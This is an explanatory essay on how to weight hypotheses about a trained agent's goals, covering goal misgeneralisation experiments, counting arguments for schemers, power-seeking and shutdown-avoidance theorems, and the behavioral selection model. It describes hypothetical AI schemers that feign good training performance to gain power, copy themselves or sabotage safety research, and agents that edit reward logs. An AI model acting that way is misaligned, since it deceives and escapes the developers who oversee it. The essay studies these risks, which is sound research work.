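# How to Set and Justify Prior Weights on a Trained Agent's Possible Goals

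## Why an agent's training behaviour leaves its goal open

An artificial agent trained with rewards usually acts as if it were pursuing a goal. To predict what it will do outside its training conditions, an investigator has to work out what that goal is. The training record is rarely enough, because several different goals can account for everything the agent did in training. The investigator must therefore decide how likely each candidate is before seeing the results of further tests. A *goal hypothesis* is a statement of what the agent is trying to bring about that is precise enough to predict its choices in new situations. Its *prior weight* is the probability the investigator gives it before those tests.

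### How training produces an agent

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and a *reward function* assigns a number to each step. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) writes this function as R(s, a, s′), where s is the current state, a is the action the agent takes, and s′ is the next state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes the agent's behaviour. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards over time, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

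Most current agents compute their policy with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. *Gradient descent* changes these parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the training score. No step writes a goal into the network. If the finished agent has a goal, that goal arose because it was correlated with high reward.

Many parameter settings would earn the same reward, but training ends at only one of them. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning process more likely to reach one solution than another that matches the training data equally well. Both the network's design and the way gradient descent moves through the possible settings contribute to it.

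### Two goals with one training record

Suppose developers train a warehouse robot in simulation and reward it for every box of vaccine it puts in the refrigerated bay. In all ten thousand practice deliveries, the refrigerated bay is also the one nearest the entrance. The developers want the robot to learn to put boxes in the refrigerated bay, which is the *intended goal*. A robot with the goal of putting boxes in the nearest bay would make the same movements and earn the same reward in every one of these deliveries. Its goal is a *proxy goal*, one that earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere.

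Now the robot works in a building with the cold bay at the back. If it has the intended goal, it drives the vaccine to the back, while if it has the proxy goal, it just as skilfully leaves the vaccine by the door, where it spoils. The new building is a *distinguishing situation*, one in which the two goal hypotheses predict different actions.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when the reward is correct, as the robot's was. In *goal misspecification*, by contrast, the developers reward the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can have both problems.

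The word "competent" matters too, because a robot that crashed into the shelves of the new building would be showing a failure of capability, which needs a different remedy from a wrong goal. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), giving an agent a better model of its surroundings should reduce capability failures, but it would also make an agent with the wrong goal plan towards that goal more effectively.

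*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. Its best-known agent was rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game but learned to run to the end of the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) made the diagnosis more careful by reporting separate scores for distinguishing levels, where the true goal and a proxy goal call for different behaviour, and non-distinguishing levels, where they don't. Its agents did well on the non-distinguishing levels, which rules out plain incompetence. Where they scored badly on the true goal in distinguishing levels, they scored well on the proxy goal, which had played no part in their training.

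Training can also leave open whether an agent's goal is to report the truth or to match its evaluator's judgement. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts, all of which are accurate. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" are equally good policies throughout training. They give different labels when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

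### Combining a prior weight with a test

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for updating on a test. For two goal hypotheses G1 and G2 and a piece of evidence E, its odds form is:

P(G1 | E) / P(G2 | E) = [P(G1) / P(G2)] × [P(E | G1) / P(E | G2)]

The left side is the odds after the evidence. The first bracket is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence was under each goal.

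Suppose the investigator starts with odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, that the robot has the intended goal of taking boxes to the cold bay rather than the proxy goal of taking them to the nearest bay. In a test building with the cold bay at the back, the robot leaves its box by the entrance. This is weak evidence against the intended goal, because the sign on the cold bay is hard to read. A robot with the intended goal would make that mistake 20% of the time, while a robot with the proxy goal would leave its box by the entrance only 60% of the time, because pallets often block its way. The result is three times as likely under the proxy goal, so the likelihood ratio is 1/3 and the odds fall to 3 to 1. The intended goal still has a probability of 0.75.

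A second independent result of the same kind would make the odds even, and a third would make them 1 to 3. An investigator who started with equal weights would have reached 1 to 3 after the first test, so the odds depend heavily on the prior weights when there are few tests.

The ten thousand training deliveries do not change the odds between the two goals. Each delivery was equally probable under both, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1.

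Langosco and colleagues use the same rule in their definition of goal misgeneralisation: η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R), where τ is a stretch of observed behaviour, R is a reward function the agent may be pursuing, and η(R) is its prior weight. The formula works for any η, so whoever applies it has to choose one.

### Why more training data does not help

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as ill-posed. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the reward function *partially identifiable*, meaning that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data.

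Skalse and Abate work out exactly how much of an agent's reward function its behaviour leaves undetermined. In one case, the agent takes every action with some probability, and better actions with higher probability. Its complete policy then determines its reward function except for two kinds of change.

- *Potential shaping* attaches a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. What the agent gains on entering a state it gives back on leaving, so the ranking of policies stays the same.
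- *Redistribution over outcomes* shifts reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal chance. A reward of 1 in either case and a reward of 2 for A and nothing for B are then worth the same.

For an agent that takes only optimal actions, the ambiguity is larger still.

None of this does harm while the environment stays the same. In the first case, all the reward functions that fit the policy rank every possible policy identically in that environment. But if the environment changes so that B follows the action nine times in ten, the first reward function still gives 1 on average, while the second gives 0.2. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in how actions lead to outcomes, however small, each group of reward functions that fit the same policy contains some that are as far apart as possible on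 the distance measure they use. The same holds for a change in the discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what follows.

These theorems also assume that the investigator knows the agent's policy in every state. A training record doesn't provide that knowledge. For example, nobody has watched the warehouse robot in a building with the cold bay at the back.

Skalse and Abate show that no rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit the data can guarantee a correct choice. If two reward functions produce the same data, any rule returns the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them whenever the difference matters. Narrowing the list of candidates can help. For instance, requiring reward to depend only on the state and the action rules out redistribution over outcomes. But this works only when the true reward function is on the shorter list, and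 the data cannot show that it is. Prior weights are a milder restriction that favours some candidates without having to exclude the rest, and they too need support from outside the training record.

An agent's behaviour can also leave its beliefs open. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) imagines a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B and has learned their effects perfectly. Two different internal models of the disease match every observation, but they disagree about patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. For these patients, the average outcomes of A and B are 0.8 and 0.2 under one model, and 0.4 and 0.8 under the other. An observer who knew exactly what the AI was trying to maximise still could not tell which treatment it would choose for them.

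Well-designed tests can reveal more about an agent's goal than passive observation can. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an experimenter who can build new environments at will could in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent sees its whole environment, maximises perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents that run on language models.

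Friedl and colleagues prove a matching lemma about training. If two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training, and the training method may produce any agent that is capable in training, then it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside training. The lemma shows that this can happen, but not how often, which depends on the method's inductive bias.

### Degrees of belief and training frequencies

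The word "prior" can mean either an investigator's degree of belief about a particular agent's goal or a *training frequency*. A training frequency is the share of runs that would end with each goal if developers repeated the same training many times, varying only chance elements such as the random starting parameters. It is a fact about the training process whether or not anyone knows it, while a degree of belief describes the investigator's state of knowledge.

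In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), experimenters trained 100 agents to reach a red line in a maze with a black background, then made each agent choose between a yellow line and a red gem. They had expected no goal misgeneralisation, but the agents split roughly evenly between the two objects, and the experimenters could not explain why.

Somebody about to test a 101st agent from this process should nevertheless give each outcome a probability of about one half, because the new agent is another draw from the process and nothing is known that sets it apart from the others. An investigator who gave the line a probability of 90% every time would be right only about half the time. A training frequency can therefore justify a degree of belief without any theory of why the frequency is what it is.

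The justification holds only if the count is of agents rather than trials. A single agent that picks the gem in half of its trials is a different finding from a hundred agents of which half always pick it. The agents must also come from the same process, because small changes can matter. When the same experimenters replaced the background textures with plain grey in related mazes, an asymmetry they had seen earlier between colours disappeared.

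The largest models may be trained only once, so an investigator can't count how often training produces each goal and has to argue from similar training processes or from general knowledge of inductive bias. How well such arguments work is an empirical question. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a problem of predicting an agent's behaviour from its training pipeline, using agents from over 100 pipelines and more than 250 unfamiliar test environments for each.

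### Whether an agent has a goal at all

Saying that an agent has a goal need not assume much about it. Bellot and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a goal if it behaves *as if* it had one. The description is justified by predicting what the system does next. Langosco and colleagues count behaviour as goal-directed only if the hypothesis that the agent is pursuing some reward explains it better than the hypothesis that it is a device following fixed responses.

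Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and they see no general way to distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. They do not think looking inside the system resolves this either, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' raw parameters could not identify which task a network had learned. In their view, a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, and different models may fit equally well.

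The classifier experiment is narrow because it examined raw parameters, which are about the hardest place to look. Arghal and colleagues instead examined the internal activity of a language model navigating a grid, and recovered a rough map that included the target's position. This is better evidence that a network can represent a target, but the instructions supplied that target, and the map does not show what the model would pursue without them. The model's behaviour was also hard to interpret. It picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, which could reflect a small goal of its own or confusion.

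The "as if" sense is enough for setting prior weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept goal attributions as practical heuristics. Their point about detail still applies. "The nearest bay" and "the nearest bay on the ground floor" predict the same deliveries in most buildings, so the investigator has to decide whether to count them as one hypothesis or two before giving either a weight.

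## What goes wrong when every possible goal gets equal weight

The easiest way to set prior weights is to give every goal hypothesis the same one. The usual justification is the *principle of indifference*, under which someone with no reason to expect one outcome over another should give them equal probability. But the weights then depend on how the investigator divides up the possibilities, as happened with the two versions of "the nearest bay".

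### One principle, many answers

Suppose an investigator considers two hypotheses about the warehouse robot, that it has the intended goal of taking boxes to the cold bay and that it has some other goal. Equal weights give the intended goal a probability of 1/2. A colleague replaces "some other goal" with nine specific goals, such as taking boxes to the nearest bay, to the bay with the brightest lights or to the bay with the widest door. Equal weights now give the intended goal a probability of 1/10, although the colleague has no more evidence than the investigator. Their probabilities would still differ widely after one or two weak tests.

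Belrose and Pope (2024) give other examples in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Equal weights for the six faces of a die give the right answer, but equal weights for every orientation in which it could come to rest would imply that dice regularly land on their corners. They also cite the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, which makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. Equal weight for equal ranges of length gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube's side is at most half a metre. The same cubes have faces of at most a quarter of a square metre and volumes of at most an eighth of a cubic metre, so equal weight for equal ranges of area gives 1/4, and equal weight for equal ranges of volume gives 1/8.

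Belrose and Pope think coins and dice don't support the principle, because people design them to land on each side equally often. They also consider a fix from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply the principle only to the variable that explains the others. If the factory's machine sets the side length and the volume follows from it, the possible lengths get equal weight rather than the possible volumes.

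For a trained agent, Huemer's rule would support equal weights over goals only if the goal came first and the behaviour followed from it. That would be true if the network had a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that pursues whatever is in it. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a design, since training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts. One commenter on their essay replied that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet they became modular. But if having a goal just means behaving as if one had it, the goal is a description that predicts behaviour, and Huemer's rule gives no reason to start with equal weights over goals.

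### The counting argument for schemers

The best-known use of this kind of reasoning concerns *schemers*, agents that perform well in training to gain power later for some other goal. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether training would produce a schemer, assuming it produces a goal-directed agent that understands how its developers are training it. The counting argument has four steps.

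1. An agent that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it must want gold coins, or something that nearly always accompanies them, or else the reward itself. An agent that wants the reward itself is a *reward-seeker*.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. It might want as many paperclips as possible over all time, or staples, or happiness. Each of these gives it a reason to do well in training now, provided that doing so is a good way to gain power.
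3. There are therefore "more" schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. Other things equal, gradient descent should be expected to produce a schemer.

The argument depends heavily on the proviso in the second step. The proviso draws on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that most final goals make the same intermediate goals, such as power, worth pursuing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences establishes this idea in a form strong enough to show that AI systems will seek power. Carlsmith also has doubts about the proviso. One is that training may keep changing an agent's goal however well the agent performs, in which case good performance doesn't protect the goal.

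The third step compares the sizes of two sets of goals. There seem to be infinitely many possible goals, so the comparison requires a *measure*, a rule that assigns a size to each set. Carlsmith acknowledges this and uses "count" as a loose stand-in for a measure.

The move from the third step to the fourth relies on equal weights. Counting schemers predicts the result of training only if gradient descent is about as likely to produce any one high-reward agent as any other, or if the investigator knows too little to weight them differently. Carlsmith isn't persuaded of either, because gradient descent may favour one whole class of agents. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, equal weights for restaurants give a probability of 10/11 that Bob ate Chinese food. Equal weights for the two cuisines give 1/2, but neither figure is a good guide if Bob prefers Mexican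 food.

When training selects strongly among goals, the number of goals of each kind is weak evidence of which kind will result. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that is not schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million.

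For these reasons Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. On this version, there seem to be many ways for an agent to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good account of why training would avoid it. The number of goals still distinguishes scheming from stranger possibilities, though it no longer fixes a probability. Carlsmith wouldn't reason the same way about an agent that performs well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since only one peculiar goal would produce such an agent.

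Carlsmith calls the hazy version unprincipled, but it accounts for a good part of his overall estimate of about 25% that training roughly like today's would produce a schemer, given an agent capable of scheming. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also treats counting as one consideration among several. Counting favours schemers over agents that seek reward or continued selection, while the extra reasoning that scheming requires weighs against schemers. One commenter on the post objects that counting arguments are invalid unless they start from the inductive biases of neural networks.

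### The same reasoning applied to memorisation

Belrose and Pope test the argument on a question whose answer is already known. A network that *overfits* has memorised its training examples and performs badly on new ones. To generalise, a network must compute a fairly specific function, while an overfitting network can do almost anything with examples it hasn't seen. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so by the same argument gradient descent should, other things equal, produce one of them.

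One example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions from pairs to answers. The training set had 992 problems, and about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 of the functions answer all of them correctly. On any other problem, only one in 19,999 of these remaining functions gives the right answer. An investigator who gave the remaining functions equal weight would be practically certain that the network would fail on new problems, but it learned to answer them correctly.

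Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad functions. The researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks classified the training examples almost perfectly but were less than 53% accurate on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new examples, even though many of the bad solutions lay close to its path.

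Gradient descent doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the training data. Belrose and Pope conclude that neither the strict nor the hazy counting argument gives any reason to expect schemers, and they put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The parody refutes the rule of inference, but it isn't enough to support the low estimate. A network can generalise well and still have an unintended goal, as Langosco and colleagues' coin-game agent did. A schemer would also pursue the same goal in familiar and unfamiliar situations, so the rarity of overfitting doesn't by itself make schemers rare. Belrose and Pope's estimate therefore depends on their separate reasons to think that networks are biased against scheming, including a tendency to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little.

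### Ignorance of the biases, or a story about them

Carlsmith distinguishes two positions in his reply. In the first, an investigator gives schemers substantial weight because they know very little about which goals gradient descent favours. In the second, the investigator has a theory about the inductive biases, for example that they favour simple goals, and argues that this bias helps or hurts schemers. The hazy argument belongs to the first position. Similarly, someone who knows only that a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others can reasonably take seriously the possibility that Bob ate Chinese food, without thinking that he chose at random.

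On this view, the fact that neural networks generalise well is a discovery about their biases. It doesn't show that someone unaware of it should have been confident that they would fail to. To count against schemers, the discovery would have to reveal a bias towards something schemers lack. Commenting on the essay, Carlsmith grants that direct evidence of such a bias could make schemers quite unlikely, whatever the count of possible goals had suggested.

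This defends the hazy argument against the parody but doesn't supply a number. "Substantial" could mean 10% or 60%, and we can't use ignorance to choose between them, because the principle of indifference gives a different figure for each way of dividing the goals. An investigator can use the argument to decide that scheming is worth testing for, but anyone who needs a prior weight for Bayes' rule has to take the second position and defend some account of the biases.

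### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose work Carlsmith cites as a source of the counting argument, takes the second position. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger accepts that counting functions wrongly predicts overfitting, and proposes counting the ways to implement each function, which in a neural network are the parameter settings that compute it. Many settings compute the same function, and the number varies greatly between functions. Hubinger doesn't think anyone understands parameter settings well enough to count them directly, and so uses programs written as strings of bits instead.

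Suppose a fair coin toss decides each bit of an endless string of 0s and 1s. If a program requires k particular bits at the start and ignores the rest, the chance of getting it is 2^−k. Each additional required bit halves the program's share of the strings. Treating individual bits equally therefore strongly favors short programs, so counting strings weights programs by simplicity.

This removes the false prediction. A program that memorised the 992 sums would need about 14 bits for each, or roughly 14,000 bits. A program that adds is far shorter, so it gets an overwhelmingly larger share of the weight. The bits that set the memorising program's answers to unseen problems can take any value, but this doesn't offset its extra length, because all the adding program's remaining bits can take any value too.

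The count can nevertheless favour schemers. Hubinger supposes that the two kinds of agent have equally long programs apart from the part that specifies the goal. If the intended goal takes *a* bits to specify, the share of programs with that goal is 2^−*a*. A schemer's goal takes *l* bits to specify "pursue something in the long term" and another *b* bits to specify what. Any particular schemer therefore has a share of 2^−(*l*+*b*), but schemers as a class have 2^−*l*, because every setting of the *b* bits gives a schemer.

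For example, if a = 30, l = 20 and b = 25, the intended goal is 2^15 (32,768) times as likely as any one schemer's goal, but all the schemers' goals together are 2^10 (1,024) times as likely as the intended goal.

The conclusion depends on l being smaller than a, which Hubinger says one could dispute. Another commenter pointed out that the comparison counts only one non-scheming goal that earns high reward, when there may be many close correlates of reward, and Hubinger agreed. In the example, 1,024 such goals of 30 bits each would have a combined share of 2^−20, the same as all the schemers together.

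Critics in the same discussion also denied that this is indifference, since it assumes that shorter programs are more likely, and they saw no reason why facts about bit strings should carry over to neural networks. The first objection is partly about the word "indifference", because the preference for short programs does follow from fair coin tosses. The second is more serious, because Hubinger regards the model only as a first approximation to the real biases of training, and nobody has measured the lengths a, l and b for any network.

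### A uniform draw from the goals that fit training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) explicitly assume equal weights and derive a theorem from that assumption. They represent a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state of the environment. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every list under which the trained agent's action in each state it visited during training was the best available. For the coin-game agent, the set includes goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar then assume that training draws the agent's goal uniformly from this set.

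The agent enters a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. Shutting down leads to a final state whose reward the agent collects once. The other actions lead to states that the agent didn't see in training, some of which it can visit repeatedly. Rewards are never negative, and the discount factor is high enough that repeated visits to at least one of these states are worth more than a single visit.

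The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose that under some goal compatible with training, the shutdown state is worth 10 and a room that the agent can revisit is worth 2 per visit. If all future visits, after discounting, are worth three visits now, the room is worth 6 in total and the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes the room worth 30 and shutdown worth 2, so the agent stays on. The new goal is also compatible with training, because the agent visited neither state during training.

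If there are n such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has n different partners that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is at least 90% with nine rooms and at least 99% with 99.

The argument works for any distribution, uniform or not, that stays the same when the rewards of unseen states are swapped. But this is a strong assumption about generalisation, since it means that the agent's training has no bearing on which unseen states it values. In a new building, a robot with a goal drawn this way would be no more likely to be attracted to a cold bay, or to the nearest bay, than to a stairwell. In the parody, every answer to an unseen sum is equally likely in the same way.

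Real agents don't behave like this. The coin-game agent learned an unintended goal closely related to what it had seen in training, and it kept pursuing that goal in new levels. Krakovna and Kramar would like later work to relax two of their simplifying assumptions: the random draw, and the agent's inability to get back from the new state to any state it knew in training. They prove that training rewards alone don't rule out goals that favour avoiding shutdown, but the high probability of such a goal comes from the random draw.

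The same caution applies to the *random agent* in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which has a randomly generated utility function and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The random agent represents ignorance of an agent's final goals and helps in working out which options would be best under most goals, but it doesn't model how training selects a goal.

### What a count can support

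Counting is still part of any calculation about a class of goals. If a class C contains N goals and their average prior weight is w, then

P(C) = N × w.

For schemers (S) and non-schemers (NS), the odds are

P(S) / P(NS) = (N_S / N_NS) × (w_S / w_NS).

The strict counting argument uses the ratio of counts and sets the ratio of average weights to 1. In Carlsmith's invented case, the ratio of counts is 2^100, so the odds would be even if schemers had an average weight 2^100 times smaller. The addition network shows that a difference in weight can more than offset a far larger difference in counts.

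Once an investigator has defended a measure, the count can show that a class deserves a high probability even though each of its members is unlikely, as in Hubinger's example. Likewise, twenty proxy goals with a weight of 0.02 each have a combined weight of 0.4, but an investigator who considered them one at a time might dismiss them all.

Equal weights can also be right within a group of goals if the training process treats those goals alike. If the robot's simulator shows each warehouse and its mirror image equally often, and the network's design favours neither side, "prefer the left-hand bay" and "prefer the right-hand bay" should get the same weight. Without this symmetry, the investigator's ignorance about which goal the robot learned would not justify equal weights.

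A defended measure also keeps the weights from depending on how finely someone lists the goals. If "the nearest bay" has a weight of 0.3 and the investigator divides it into a version for the ground floor and a version for any floor, the two versions share the 0.3, and the intended goal's weight doesn't change.

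## Weighting goals by how well they fit the training signal

The *fit* of a goal is how much reward an agent with that goal would have received in training, or how strongly any other form of selection would have favoured that agent. Other things equal, goals with better fit should get higher prior weights.

In reinforcement learning, the agent plays through many *episodes*, each one attempt at a task from start to finish. When an action leads to more reward than usual, the algorithm makes that action more likely in similar situations by strengthening whatever computations in the agent's network produced it. A goal that keeps leading to well-rewarded actions therefore gains influence over the agent, while a goal that leads to poorly rewarded actions loses it.

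### How to estimate fit

To estimate a goal's fit, the investigator works out what a competent agent with that goal would do in each kind of training episode, scores this behaviour with the reward function that the developers used, and averages the scores over the episodes in the proportions in which they occurred. In symbols,

F(G) = E[R(π_G, e)],

where π_G is the policy of a competent agent with goal G, e is a random training episode, and R is the total reward that the policy earns in it. R has to include any mistakes in the reward function, because those mistakes shaped the agent too.

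In Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible goal set, a goal either fits the training signal or doesn't. A graded measure is more useful for real agents, because their training stops short of the best possible policy.

Suppose each episode is worth at most one point. An agent pursuing the intended goal earns the point every time, and an agent pursuing a proxy goal behaves differently in 1% of episodes. Even if the second agent earns nothing in those episodes, it averages 0.99 points, compared with 1.00 for the first. In general, the gap in fit between the two goals is the share of episodes where the agents behave differently, multiplied by the average number of points lost in those episodes.

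Whether a gap of 0.01 matters depends on how strongly training selects. The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives a rough estimate. It multiplies the odds of one type over another by e^(sΔ), where Δ is the gap in fit and s is the total strength of selection. If a network starts out 100 times as inclined towards the proxy as towards the intended goal, and s = 200, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the intended goal's odds by e^2, or about 7.4, which leaves the proxy ahead by more than 13 to 1. A gap of 0.1 multiplies them by e^20, or about 485 million, which puts the intended goal ahead by nearly 5 million to 1.

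Nobody has measured s for a real training run, and gradient descent only loosely resembles natural selection. But the example shows why fit alone can't set the weights. When goals differ little in fit, the starting inclination decides the result, and that inclination depends on other things, such as how simple a goal is, how fast an agent can act on it, and what a model learned in pretraining.

### CoinRun

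The best-known experiment on goals that fit the training signal equally well dates from the early 2020s, and its agents were tiny by current standards. Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the episode and gives 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent saw only the screen's pixels and trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels.

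The goals "get the coin" and "move right" fit the training levels equally well. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

The agent might also have been heading for the end wall, a goal that fit the training signal equally well. To test this, the experimenters built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. It reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" described its behaviour better. Yet the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Over 950 images, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates. The agent's behaviour and its critic therefore reflected different proxies, neither of which was the intended goal.

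The experimenters then varied the share of training levels in which they placed the coin at random. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels made agents far more likely to go for it, and larger shares helped further. The experimenters also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end reached it more often than that, which suggests that it still influenced them somewhat.

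A gap in fit of at most 0.02 was enough to change which goal the agents learned in CoinRun, but a gap that small isn't always enough. In a maze game from the same study, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that appeared somewhere in a region of the upper right corner. As the experimenters enlarged the region, "go to the corner" became a worse guide to the cheese, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

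### Rare distinguishing situations

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives the 1% example a formal basis. Suppose a share α of training levels distinguishes the proxy from the true goal, returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average return. The paper proves that if α is no larger than ε, one of these acceptable policies pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. If a share β of deployment levels distinguishes the two goals, and pursuing the proxy can reduce the return by at least C in each, this policy falls short of the best possible return by more than βC. For example, with β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, a policy within 0.01 of the best return in training could fall more than 0.45 short after deployment.

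The theorem shows that such a policy exists, and the paper used three small grid worlds to examine how often training finds one. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. The third has keys and chests. In the corner and chest worlds, training on a fixed mixture of levels produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, 1% was enough to prevent this. Together with the 2% from CoinRun, these results rule out a single threshold below which gaps in fit stop mattering. Without a figure from a similar environment, an investigator should treat gaps of a few per cent as weak grounds for preferring one goal.

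The paper's remedy is *minimax regret* training, in which an adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and the agent trains on those. *Regret* is the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese. Under the paper's second theorem, a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best return after deployment, for any mixture of levels that the adversary could have chosen.

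Practical versions of the method did better than ordinary training in most cases. All of them learned the right goal in the corner world when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible return for each level. Without that program, the method has to use the highest return the agent has achieved so far in a level. This worked badly in the chest world, where the agent rarely gets a high return by luck, and one version did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs correct rewards in the rare levels. An adversary that can only replay levels will never show the agent a kind of level that its generator doesn't produce.

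Prior weights therefore have to use fit averaged over the episodes the agent actually played. If an adversary raises the share of distinguishing levels from 1% to 30%, the worst-case fit of the proxy falls from 0.99 to 0.70.

### The behavioral selection model

Coins and cheese are easy to list as candidate goals, but a language model trained on coding tasks could have learned to care about a much wider range of things, including the training process itself. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out a way to estimate fit for such agents in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025).

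Their unit of analysis is the *cognitive pattern*, any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. A pattern is selected if it gains influence. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI believes will lead to some result X, which can be as small as a closing bracket in code. This is again an "as if" description.

The next step is a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the simplest version, the AI's actions affect how many test cases its code passes and its score from a *reward model*, a second network that rates its output. The episode's reward is the sum of these two numbers. Higher reward makes training strengthen the patterns behind the actions, which gives those patterns influence when the finished AI is in use. That influence leads to further effects, such as money or power for whatever the AI is pursuing.

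The investigator estimates a motivation's fit by finding its goal, X, on the graph and asking whether an AI that pursued X would cause itself to be selected. An AI that wants its tests to pass would, because passing tests raises reward. An AI that wants a high number in the log file where the developers record rewards gets selected if its best option is to pass the tests. But if it can edit the log file without changing the reward used in training, it does that instead, which gives it no selection advantage. The fit of some motivations therefore depends on what the AI can do.

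Three kinds of motivation come out as maximally fit in this graph.

*Fitness-seekers* want either influence in deployment or something just before it in the causal chain. Reward-seekers are the standard example, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that anyone who finds them plausible should take AIs with closely related goals equally seriously, such as an AI that wants to be selected for deployment. These two AIs behave differently when developers test them by credibly offering high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker takes the offer even though the developers will then retrain it, while an AI that wants to be deployed declines.

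*Schemers* want something that comes after selection in the chain. They are maximally fit only while selection is their best route to it. A schemer may lose reward by trying to copy itself to another computer or by deliberately doing poor safety research. It can also mistake a trap for a real opportunity and get caught.

The remaining kind is a mixture of narrower drives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a *kludge*. One drive might be to make tests pass, another to sound agreeable to the reward model, and a third to follow a fixed habit in one type of task. At the right strengths, these drives together produce the same behaviour as reward-seeking. Mixtures do worse in new training environments, where the AI knows what would earn reward but has no drive suited to it. Each time this happens, training strengthens more general motivations. But developers may use only a few reward functions, in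 which case one drive for each would be enough.

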